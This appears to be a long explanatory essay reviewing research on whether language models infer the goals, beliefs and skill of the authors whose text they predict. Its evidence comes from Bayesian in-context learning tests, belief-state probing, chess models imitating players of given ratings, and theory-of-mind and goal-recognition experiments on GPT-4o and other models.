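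In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that the hidden variable has to include much more than the author. They compare a corpus to footage from a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. In their view, a capable model infers which state of the world probably produced the text and predicts what the camera would record next. They consider it implausible that large models simulate only an author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. In live football commentary, for example, the reporter's goals barely change during a match, and the next sentence depends mostly on what happens on the field.

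They expect a model to represent the author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events. Their theory also allows a model to explain an action by an event rather than a goal. Suppose a text reports that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, but if it has the information that he grew up there, it might infer that he left because of an earthquake.

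The theories differ in what they say a model infers and in how much they claim about its internals. Andreas claims that real models sometimes contain representations of an agent's mental state. Hubinger and colleagues think their theory plausibly describes current models, but present the backward inference as a way of thinking about those models.

### What a good predictor can leave out

The mixture formula holds for any hidden variable. Averaging over the author's shoe size instead of the author's goals would give the same prediction, so the formula can't show that a model represents goals. Agarwal and colleagues similarly note that their proof establishes which predictions are best, but not whether a given network can learn to make them.

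They tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one task, each sequence used a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. Since each input appears only once, the best prediction for the next output divides the probability equally among the outputs not yet used. The network trained on only 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so it could not have memorized them. Its predictions differed from the exact answer by about 0.001 bits on average. But a program can do this well without considering any pairings, by crossing off each output as it appears.

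The list of used outputs is a sufficient summary because it contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. Formally, a summary s(x) of the past x is sufficient if p(future | x) = p(future | s(x)). A sufficient summary of a text doesn't have to distinguish authors whose different goals always lead to the same words, just as predicting the customer's walks doesn't require knowing whether she loves tea or hates it and seeks it out anyway.

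Models seem to store information about more than the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found that transformers' internal states encode probabilities over the hidden states of the process that generated their training data. These probabilities contain information about the entire future of the sequence. But the hidden states don't have to be goals, so the finding is compatible with both direct recognition and inverse planning.

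The two accounts lead to different predictions when a familiar author faces a new obstacle. Suppose a town council wants to charge for library cards, and residents write to the newspaper for or against the fee. Having the library is worth 5 to Ana, and the fee is worth −3. Her neighbor Ben never uses the library and dislikes the fee as much as she does. Assume that each writes as though the letter will decide the matter, and that the softmax rule applies with β = 1.

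Normally the library stays open with or without the fee. Ana gets 5 − 3 = 2 if she supports the fee and 5 if she opposes it, so she opposes it with probability 0.95. Ben gets −3 if he supports it and 0 if he opposes it, so he also opposes it with probability 0.95. Now the council announces that it will close the library unless it can charge the fee. Ana still gets 2 from supporting the fee but now gets 0 from opposing it, while Ben's payoffs stay the same.

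| Predictor | Author | Opposes fee when library is safe | Opposes fee when library would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Ana | 95% | 12% |
| Planner | Ben | 95% | 95% |
| Table of author types | Ana | 95% | 95% |
| Table of author types | Ben | 95% | 95% |

The table of author types records how often each kind of person has opposed fees. It predicts ordinary letters as well as the planner does, so training on them favors neither. The planner does better only when the library is at risk, and only if it has learned from something else, such as Ana's letters about the children's story hour, that she values the library. If the planner is right about her, it needs about 3.4 fewer bits than the table for each such letter. If one letter in a thousand is like this, the average reduction is about 0.003 bits per letter.

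The case for the planner gets stronger as situations become more varied. With 1,000 goals and 1,000 obstacles, a full table needs a million entries, while a planner needs 2,000 descriptions and a method for combining them. A network with limited capacity might do better to learn the method. But it could also learn something in between, such as the rule that people accept a small loss to avoid a large one. This rule correctly predicts what Ana writes without a general ability to plan. And a real corpus probably contains many letters from people who accepted a fee to save something they loved, so a table built from it might already have the right entry.

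### Planning in a single pass

Inverse planning also has to fit within the computation a model can do. A transformer computes each prediction in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Adding more text lets it do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Andreas points out that standard planning algorithms search through branching possibilities for as long as the problem requires, which a network of fixed depth can't do in general.

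*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) relates this limit to a class of problems, called TC⁰, that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in this class. Deciding whether one-way streets connect two places on a map, a basic part of planning a route, is probably outside it, though this depends on an unproven conjecture about circuits. A transformer can solve the problem if its depth grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the map's size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits 2024 work by Chen and colleagues with establishing the first limits on multi-layer language models without relying on such a conjecture.

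Experiments on route-finding have found a low limit in practice too. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested how many steps ahead models could learn to search in a single pass. GPT-4o managed only two more steps than a small eight-layer transformer. Larger models improved more at handling many branches than at looking further ahead. If the same holds for text, a model might be able to compare many possible authors in one pass, as long as each has a short plan.

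Writing out the reasoning removes much of this limit, because each pass can build on the text from earlier passes. In *The Depth Ceiling*, models that could write down their search and backtrack from dead ends solved problems that required looking twenty steps ahead, the most tested. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) found that transformers could solve three such arithmetic problems only by writing out intermediate steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that the number of written steps matters, because a transformer stays within TC⁰ if that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

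A base model predicting someone else's text can't write out its reasoning between the author's words. Any inverse planning it does must therefore be shallow, or a learned shortcut that gives similar answers. This may often be enough, since many sentences serve plans only a step or two long, and authors who explain their reasoning write down some of the steps. A model that reasons in writing can compare possible authors at length before answering a question about them, so its success on such questions is weak evidence about how it predicts the next word of an ordinary text.

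### Are the predictions Bayesian?

The mixture formula also implies the martingale property, which researchers can test without looking inside a model. Under this property, imagined outcomes shouldn't change a forecast on average, because they contain no new information. Suppose a coin has come up heads in six of ten tosses, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The probability of heads on the next toss is 7/12, or 0.583. If we imagine that toss coming up heads, the forecast for the following one rises to 8/13, and if we imagine tails, it falls to 7/13. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 0.583.

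In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested models including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations, had it generate more, and checked whether its predictions drifted. After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they generated another 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent when they generated 100. Most models failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They focused on short series because small errors accumulate over long ones. A 1% chance of an error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one over 100 steps.

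Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much accuracy they lose as a result. An exact Bayesian would ignore the order of the coin tosses, for example, but a language model's predictions often change with it. After 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction higher than a Bayesian's when there were two possible outcomes, and 0.039 bits higher when there were four. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps any outcome from getting a probability near zero. The model's predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequencies, especially after few observations. It did worse at predicting numbers from a linear relationship, where its loss was still 0.131 bits higher than a Bayesian's after 100 examples.

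In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. They suggest that the model gets information about its own uncertainty from its earlier answers. If so, the model may become consistent by using those answers, and its consistency is weaker evidence that it held a coherent estimate from the start.

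None of these experiments required a model to infer an author, and a model could approximate Bayes' rule without planning. But the martingale property also applies to inferences about authors. Suppose a Bayesian reads a text and assigns probability 0.6 to its author believing that rutabagas are sentient. If the Bayesian then wrote many continuations and re-estimated that probability after each one, the new estimates would average 0.6. To know whether 0.6 was the right starting point, an experimenter would need a corpus whose authors and their habits are known exactly.

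## Models trained on sequences whose authors are known

To get a corpus with known authors, researchers can invent the authors. They choose each author's beliefs and writing style, generate the texts, and train a network to predict them. They can then compare the network's inferences about an author with those implied by Bayes' rule.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten propositions drawn at random from its author's beliefs. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without author labels and trained an LSTM to predict them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary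 forward. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles.

To judge that score, we need to know how well anyone could do. Assume that sets A and B are the same size and share no propositions, that each proposition is one token, and that authors may repeat themselves. An article that mixes the two kinds of proposition must come from an O author. An article with only A-type propositions so far probably comes from an A author, but an O author could have written it by chance. Each further A-type proposition halves the odds of that. After five of them,

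P(A author | five A-type propositions) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/32) = 32/33 = 0.97.

The best strategy is therefore to guess "A author" here, which fails only when an O author writes five propositions of one kind. That occurs in 1/16 of O articles (1/32 for five of type A and 1/32 for five of type B). O authors write a third of all articles, so the lowest possible error rate is 1/3 × 1/16, or 2.1%. The network's 98% accuracy is about what exact Bayesian inference would achieve. But Andreas specifies only that A and B differ. If they overlapped, the author types would be harder to tell apart, and even exact inference would be less accurate.

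The network also wrote the three types of article in nearly the same proportions as an exact Bayesian, which would produce about a third of each. Of the network's articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an O author. Occasional errors would explain the small surplus of O articles, because one stray B-type proposition turns an A article into an O article.

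Andreas then tested whether the network's state affects what it writes by starting it from its average state on A articles. It wrote A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. If that figure counts whole articles, it matches how confident a Bayesian would be that the author is type A after reading three A-type propositions (8/9), and the average state would have acted like a fairly confident guess about the author.

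So the network passes both the recovery and dependence tests, with nearly ideal accuracy on the recovery test. But it could pass them by direct recognition alone, since it only has to keep track of whether each kind of proposition has appeared and how many there have been. The authors have beliefs but list them at random, whereas, as Andreas acknowledges, people write to achieve specific goals.

### Storing more than the best guess

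A network could identify the most likely author without tracking how likely the others are. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a network represents the full posterior, meaning the probability of every possible author. They used 784 rectangles on a grid as the authors, each generating random points inside itself. Telling a small rectangle from a larger one that contains it is the same problem as telling an A author from an O author. If five points all fall in one half of a large rectangle, they are 32 times as likely under a smaller rectangle that covers only that half.

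Zhang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to predict the next point, then trained a linear probe to recover all 784 probabilities from the transformer's internal state. The probe identified the right rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. On an unevenly spaced grid, which made the task harder, the figures were 66% and 88.5%.

The network might have stored every point it saw, and the probe might have computed the source from those points. To check this, the researchers used a similar task in which the network read numbers drawn from a bell curve. Its state at the tenth number encoded the numbers' average and spread well. It also encoded the tenth number perfectly but the previous nine only roughly, so the network had mostly kept what it needed to predict the next number.

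Unlike a rectangle, which stays the same throughout a sequence, an author's state of mind can change from one sentence to the next. Hidden Markov models are a simple way to represent a changing source. At each step, the source is in one of several hidden states, which determines the chance of each token and of each possible next state. Researchers call an observer's probabilities for the hidden states a "belief state", though the source needn't believe anything.

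An example from Shai and colleagues shows why a predictor should keep track of these probabilities. A source writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats the cycle. A reader who starts at an unknown point should give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, and so should a reader who has seen only a 1 followed by a 0. But if the next digit is 0, the second reader can be certain that a 1 will follow, while the first should give it a probability of only 2/3. A network that stored only its prediction for the next digit would lose this difference. Similarly, two authors might be equally likely to write the next word but be taking the argument in different directions.

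They tested this with a process that has 36 possible belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's internal states closely followed the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This suggests that the network stored more than its prediction for the next token. The information about belief states was spread across the layers, and no single layer contained all of it.

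Shai and colleagues propose that a language model could treat each user as a separate process, inferring from the text both which user is writing and what state that user is in. Their experiments didn't test this, since the processes had only three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. They also didn't test whether the network reaches its belief states by Bayesian updating.

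In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. In every case, linear probes on the best layer recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the encoded belief state with another, the model's next prediction moved toward what the new one implied. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect.

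The models' predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a program that uses only the last three to five letters, and needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters to do so. A letter to a newspaper is far too short for a model to learn at this speed. But a language model has probably trained on many letters to newspapers from similar authors, whereas these processes were new to it. Balcells and colleagues also leave open whether the additional information in the belief states affects predictions beyond the next token.

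### Extending an author's habits to a new subject

Knowing what kind of person wrote a text is most useful for predicting what they will say about something they haven't mentioned yet. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested this with invented agents that write equations. Each arithmetic symbol has a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, that some agents use instead. Every equation begins with a token that names the agent, so the language model doesn't have to infer who is writing. It has to predict how that agent will use a symbol that never appeared in the agent's training equations.

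In one version, two of the agents that used all four symbols in training were usually right about every symbol, and a third was usually wrong about every symbol. The network then predicted that a new agent who had been right about three symbols would be right about the fourth. In the other version, each of those three agents was right about only two symbols, with little overlap. The network's predictions showed no clear pattern. The network favored the false answer for the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in training was wrong about the fourth symbol.

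These predictions depend on resemblance to familiar agents, as did those from the table of author types that gave wrong predictions for Ana's letters about the library. The network can extend an author's habits to a new subject if the training data contains a group of authors who share those habits, without needing a model of why anyone makes mistakes.

Joshi and colleagues also asked how the network produces a wrong answer. Whether the agent was truthful or not, probes recovered the true answer from the network's last layer at least 92% of the time, and the false answer at least 79% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation scored below 50% in the comparison for the true answer and about 25% in the one for the false answer. The researchers conclude that the network computes both answers and then selects the one that fits the agent. If so, when the network writes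 as a mistaken agent, it does the correct calculation as well as the agent's.

### Chess players as authors

A game of chess is a text written by two people who plan, and their ratings measure how well they plan. Nobody has an exact model of how people at each rating choose their moves, so researchers can't compute the ideal inference as they can for the encyclopedia. They can still check whether a network encodes a player's rating and whether that encoding affects the moves it predicts.

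Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer on 16 million online chess games, written out one character at a time. The network was not given the rules or the players' ratings. A probe on its internal states between turns 25 and 35 distinguished players of the white pieces rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe scored 69.3% on an untrained network, so much of its success comes from traces of skill in the moves, but training made skill considerably easier to recover. Karvonen also tried the harder task of estimating exact ratings, and the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network.

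To test whether the network's moves depend on its estimate of the player's skill, Karvonen averaged its internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players. If they do, adding the resulting vector to the internal states should make the network play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should make the network play like a weaker one. The table shows how often the network beat the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish.

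| Start of the game | Skill vector subtracted | No change | Skill vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Karvonen suggests an explanation for the second row: the network infers from the random moves that the players are weak, and therefore predicts more weak moves. Adding the vector should not have helped so much if the network had simply been unable to handle strange positions. The result is good evidence that a network trained only to predict moves can infer players' skill and use it in its predictions. It doesn't rule out that the vector improves play directly, without representing an estimate of who is playing.

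Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixture of Masters* that networks trained on many players' games blur individual styles together, and they fine-tune separate copies of Karvonen's network on the games of ten grandmasters. But a network could infer the player and still blur styles, because the best prediction averages over the possible players until it is clear who is playing. Frisoni and colleagues also measured the networks' strength by having them always play the most likely move, which favors common choices over distinctive ones.

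### How does a network imitate a weaker player?

A network could imitate a weak player by reproducing the player's reasoning, searching fewer moves ahead and overlooking some threats. Or it could evaluate the position well, unlike the player, and then distort the result, as the equation network seems to do when it picks a false answer.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies how Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human chess moves, including mistakes, imitates a known level of skill. Maia-2 receives both players' ratings as input, so the study doesn't test whether a network can infer skill. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating setting but the best move at higher ones.

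They trained probes for 172 features of a position, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating setting. Maia-2 therefore encodes threats even when it predicts a move that leaves them unanswered, whereas a human beginner who leaves a knight to be captured often hasn't noticed the danger.

The researchers then tried to recover the stronger move. They retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. An output layer trained only on internal states from the highest rating setting still reached 80.0%. Without retraining, amplifying internal features related to the threat raised the share to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

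This looks like distortion of a strong evaluation, but the jump to 82.8% is weaker evidence for that than it seems. The researchers trained a separate output layer for each feature and tested it on positions where that feature mattered. The choice of layer therefore gave a hint about what mattered in the position, which a player doesn't get. On positions where other features mattered, these layers mostly did worse than the original. The low-rating states clearly contain the information needed for a strong move, but the network may not have combined it into one.

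Jiao and colleagues caution that their results don't show where in the network the weakening normally happens. The 172 features can also be determined from the current board, so they provide little evidence of how far ahead the network looks. The study is evidence against the idea that Maia-2 plays badly because it fails to detect threats. It is still unknown whether Maia-2 also imitates a weak player's shorter search. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a successor, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves without an explicit search, so fairly accurate imitation doesn't require one.

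Chess also leaves out most of what a reader has to infer about an author. Nearly all players want to win, so their goal is known in advance. A player's rating is closer to β, the reliability of their choices, than to the reward they seek.

### Agents with different goals

*Machine Theory of Mind*, by Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), comes closer to goal inference. Their network, ToMnet, predicts an agent's next action from its earlier movements in small grid worlds. The agents in their first experiments act at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. In one population, most agents nearly always repeat a single action, so seeing an agent step left once should raise the probability that it steps left next time from 20% to about 96%. In another population, agents vary their actions much more, and the same step should raise the probability only to 25%. ToMnet came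 close to the exact Bayesian answer for whichever population it had trained on.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that plan. Each agent preferred certain objects and used a standard planning algorithm to find a route. From past behavior, ToMnet learned to infer which objects an agent preferred and how it balanced rewards against penalties. ToMnet had no built-in forward model of planning, so the result shows that training on behavior can produce inferences about goals and penalties. But ToMnet has two advantages over an ordinary language model. It has separate components for an agent's character and its current mental state, and it can also train on other targets, such as which object the agent will end up taking. ToMnet could also have learned a shortcut that works in grids like those it trained on.

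In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) compared trained networks with an explicit inverse planner. They simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations based on their preferences and their sometimes false beliefs about which places are open. Halfway along a path, their best network predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time and the inverse planner 34.8%. At the end of the path, the network reached 55.6% and the planner 93.1%. Some of this gap arises because the network averages over all the positions on the path, which dilutes the last one. The planner also benefited from a built-in rule that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route.

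Doering and colleagues supplied the pedestrians' true goals, preferences and beliefs during training, which no text corpus does. Even so, removing the part of the network that explicitly estimates beliefs changed its accuracy in predicting goals by less than one percentage point, although the pedestrians' beliefs affected where they went. Training a network to predict well may therefore not be enough to make it represent everything that causes an author's behavior.

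In these experiments, networks infer which type of source produced a sequence, sometimes almost as well as Bayes' rule allows. Few of the experiments involve authors who plan toward different goals, and those that do give the network more help than ordinary text would. A stricter test would train a network only to predict the next token in letters by authors like Ana and Ben, and would leave out of its training data every letter that a library lover wrote when the library was about to close. The network's estimate of how often the omitted letters oppose the fee would show whether it had learned to resemble the planner or the table of author types.

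## Inferring a character's goals and beliefs from described actions

The agreement test checks whether a language model's answers to two kinds of question fit together. In the first, the experimenter describes a character's actions and asks what the character wants or believes. In the second, the experimenter states what the character wants and believes and asks what happens next. Anyone can ask a commercial model these questions, even without control over its training data, which few experimenters have.

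### Fruit and films

Muchovej and colleagues ran this test in two small invented worlds. In ContainerWorld, Jason can take fruit from the box beside him or walk to the distant basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, which makes nine possible arrangements. Jason can't see inside, so he may believe any of the nine, rightly or wrongly. He likes apples, oranges or both. That gives 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 combinations of arrangement, belief and preference. The researchers described each combination to GPT-4o and asked which container Jason would open. They recorded the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the words "box" and "basket", and treated these as its forward model.

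They then compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of several simple rule-based models. A human-like model based its predictions on Jason's beliefs, his desires and the walk, while the others left out at least one of these. GPT-4o matched the human-like model most often, in 87% of combinations. It matched a model that uses only the walk, and so always picks the box, 74% of the time, and a model that ignores the walk 28% of the time.

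GPT-4o's 87% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "box" would have matched the human-like model in 85% of combinations. Jason has a reason to cross the room only if he dislikes one fruit, thinks the box holds nothing else, and thinks the basket holds some of the other. This happens in 36 of the 243 combinations. Still, the agreement figures imply that GPT-4o chose the basket in 34 of those 36 cases and in only 29 of the other 207, so it did respond to Jason's beliefs and desires.

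MovieWorld is the same problem with a different story. A character at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or another that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture, and the character has beliefs about which kind each one is. Waiting replaces walking. Every combination in one world has a counterpart in the other, so someone with a general understanding of how people choose should give the same pattern of answers in both.

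GPT-4o's agreement with the human-like model fell to 60%, below the 85% it would have reached by always choosing the earlier film. It chose the later film in all 36 cases where the human-like model did, but also in 97 of the other 207. Its action predictions in the two worlds had a correlation of only 0.48.

Part of this drop may come from differences between the stories. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action romance. He might sensibly wait for a pure action film, which could explain up to 18 of the 97 extra choices. The wording may also matter. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked which container the character "would" take fruit from, but which screening he "should"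 go to. The second question can be read as a request for advice, which depends on what the films really are, rather than for a prediction, which depends on what he thinks they are. The prompt stated both. If the later study kept this wording, GPT-4o may have been predicting in one story and advising in the other.

### From actions back to minds

The researchers then told GPT-4o what the character did and asked for his beliefs, his desires, or both at once. They also used Bayes' rule to calculate what it should have answered, given its own action predictions. An inverse planner's answers would match the calculated ones almost perfectly.

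In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o's answers did not correlate positively with the answers its predictions implied. In the earlier version of the study, Muchovej and colleagues reported correlations in MovieWorld of 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs, and 0.13 for the two together. Their conclusion that the predictions and the inferences are unrelated is a little too strong for desires in MovieWorld, but it fits the other results.

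They also used a looser measure, which they call validity. They fed the mental state that GPT-4o inferred from an action back into the forward model and checked whether GPT-4o then predicted that action. For example, if GPT-4o infers that Jason went to the basket because he dislikes apples, it should also predict that Jason will go to the basket if he dislikes apples. Many different mental states can pass this check, so a consistent model should nearly always pass. The table shows the results and how well GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers in the other.

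| What GPT-4o inferred | Correlation between the two worlds | Validity in ContainerWorld | Validity in MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | 0.18 | 58% | 83% |
| Both together | 0.39 | 56% | 89% |

When GPT-4o had to infer a character's goal and belief together, it answered 18 questions per world, one for each combination of arrangement and action. A mental state picked at random would pass half of these on average, because one that doesn't explain going to the basket does explain going to the box. GPT-4o passed 10 of 18 in ContainerWorld, about the same as guessing, and 16 of 18 in MovieWorld.

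In MovieWorld, GPT-4o usually gave an explanation that worked, but the probabilities it assigned to the explanations mostly didn't match those implied by its own predictions. This matters for predicting text because the best prediction averages over possible authors, weighted by how probable each one is. A model that finds a possible author but gets the probabilities wrong will get the average wrong too.

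### Could GPT-4o still be an inverse planner?

Bayes' rule needs a prior, and GPT-4o may have used a different one from the prior the researchers supplied. Observers with the same forward model can draw very different conclusions if their priors differ. Suppose the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples, and Jason, who likes only apples, walks to the basket. He must think that the box holds only oranges and that the basket holds either only apples or both fruits. An observer who considered all nine possible beliefs equally likely beforehand would now give each of these two a probability of 0.5. An observer who thought people are usually right, and gave the true belief a prior of 0.8 and each of the others 0.025, would now give the true belief a probability of 0.97.

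Half of the questions also provide little evidence about Jason's beliefs and desires. In the human-like model, 23 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire lead him to open the box, so seeing him open it rules out only four. The correct posterior is then nearly flat, and small differences in the prior can have a large effect on a correlation.

These problems could explain low correlations but not the validity results, because a mental state that would not have produced the action is a bad explanation under any reasonable prior. GPT-4o's near-chance score in ContainerWorld is therefore stronger evidence against inverse planning than the correlations are. The scoring method also overestimates the probability of words that span several tokens, such as "dislikes". Muchovej and colleagues doubt that this affected their findings, though it could distort the answers about desires more than those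 about beliefs.

GPT-4o had to answer in a fixed format, without first writing out its reasoning. This is a serious limitation for measuring what GPT-4o can work out when given time, but a less serious one for studying how models predict text, because a base model can't write out its reasoning between an author's words either. However, GPT-4o is a post-trained model that was answering questions rather than continuing an author's text, and it may represent things about a character that its answers don't use.

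Muchovej and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. They expected other models to do similarly, but they tested only this one, and the abstract in the conference proceedings limits the conclusion to GPT-4o. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the agreement test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The method needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which not every company makes available.

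Studies of newer models give some reason to expect better results. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that models trained to reason in writing answer questions about mental states more robustly, though a robust model could still fail the agreement test. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models update their probabilities on evidence more consistently with Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, 2026) found that models still generally violate the rule, but do much better when they can reason and run code. If the same holds for inferences about people, some of GPT-4o's inconsistency may come from a general weakness at updating probabilities rather than a specific difficulty with reasoning about minds.

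The test is also about Jason, not the author of the story. If GPT-4o infers anything about the author, it is probably that the author is setting a puzzle. A model could do badly on questions about Jason and still be good at inferring why a columnist picked one anecdote over another, because its training data contain far more columns than stories like Jason's.

### Models overestimate how rational people are

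Inverse planning can give consistent but wrong answers if the forward model is wrong. Many people would rather have $5 for certain than a 60% chance of $10, although the gamble pays $6 on average. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, had language models predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people.

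When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the option with the higher average payoff. People's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because GPT-4o made one all-or-nothing prediction per problem, as the rule does, while the human data are proportions. But the pattern was similar, if slightly weaker, when the researchers asked GPT-4o what proportion of people would choose each option.

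Without written reasoning, GPT-4o followed the rule less closely (0.28) but was also worse at predicting people (0.48). The researchers fitted 18 theories of choice to the answers that GPT-4-Turbo gave without reasoning. The best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes predicted that people would weigh the probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored the probabilities completely. Written reasoning thus seems to replace an erratic model of how people choose with one that is too rational.

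Liu and colleagues also gave the model 47 cases in which a person chose one of several sets of objects, and asked it to infer the person's preferences. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, its inferences had a correlation of 0.95 with those of a rational model and 0.97 with those of human observers. Like GPT-4o, people expect others to be more rational than they are, so GPT-4o drew similar inferences from people's choices even though it was poor at predicting those choices.

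This result is more favorable to inverse planning than the one from ContainerWorld. With written reasoning, the same family of models made predictions and inferences that both resembled those of a rational planner. But the predictions were about gambles and the inferences were about sets of objects, so nobody could invert the predictions and compare them with the inferences. The models could have learned separate mappings for prediction and inference that each look rational.

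An observer who overestimates how rational people are will be overconfident about their goals. In the shop example, an observer who assumed a higher β was surer that the customer wanted tea. If customers' β is really 1, an observer who assumes it is 3 will mistake coffee drinkers for tea drinkers far more often than he expects. A language model that interpreted texts this way would too readily infer a purpose behind every odd phrase or omission.

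It isn't clear that base models make this mistake about authors. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn to overestimate how rational people are because editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication. If so, the assumption could be right about published text, which is what the model has to predict, even if it is wrong about people. GPT-4o also made less rational predictions, closer to what people actually do, when the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys.

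### Does more evidence help?

Someone who infers goals from actions should do so more accurately after seeing more actions. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested this on four standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. The model received the rules of the domain, the starting situation, a list of possible goals and some of the actions an agent had taken, and had to give each goal a probability. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the true goal had the highest probability, alone or tied.

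The comparison method uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. It computes the landmarks for each goal in advance and picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions.

| Share of actions shown | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Landmark method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 47% | 67% | 45% |
| 30% | 32% | 37% | 69% | 59% |
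| 50% | 36% | 45% | 77% | 69% |
| 70% | 38% | 55% | 86% | 87% |
| 100% | 45% | 79% | 97% | 99% |

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge about which goals are likely and failed to use the evidence. This is mostly right, but GPT-4o improved in a way that accuracy alone doesn't measure. It named 4.1 goals per problem when it saw a tenth of the actions and 1.8 when it saw all of them. Keeping the same accuracy with fewer guesses requires some use of the evidence. GPT-OSS-20B's early lead over the landmark method is also smaller than it appears, because at that stage the model named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method named 1.3.

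The difference between the models may come more from written reasoning than from knowledge about goals. The researchers required the models to give probabilities before the explanation, to keep the explanation from influencing the scores. But GPT-OSS-20B generated between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4, so it probably did most of its reasoning before it began the required answer. Long output isn't enough, though, since Qwen 3.5-9B generated even more tokens and never got above 25%, often because it returned nothing at all.

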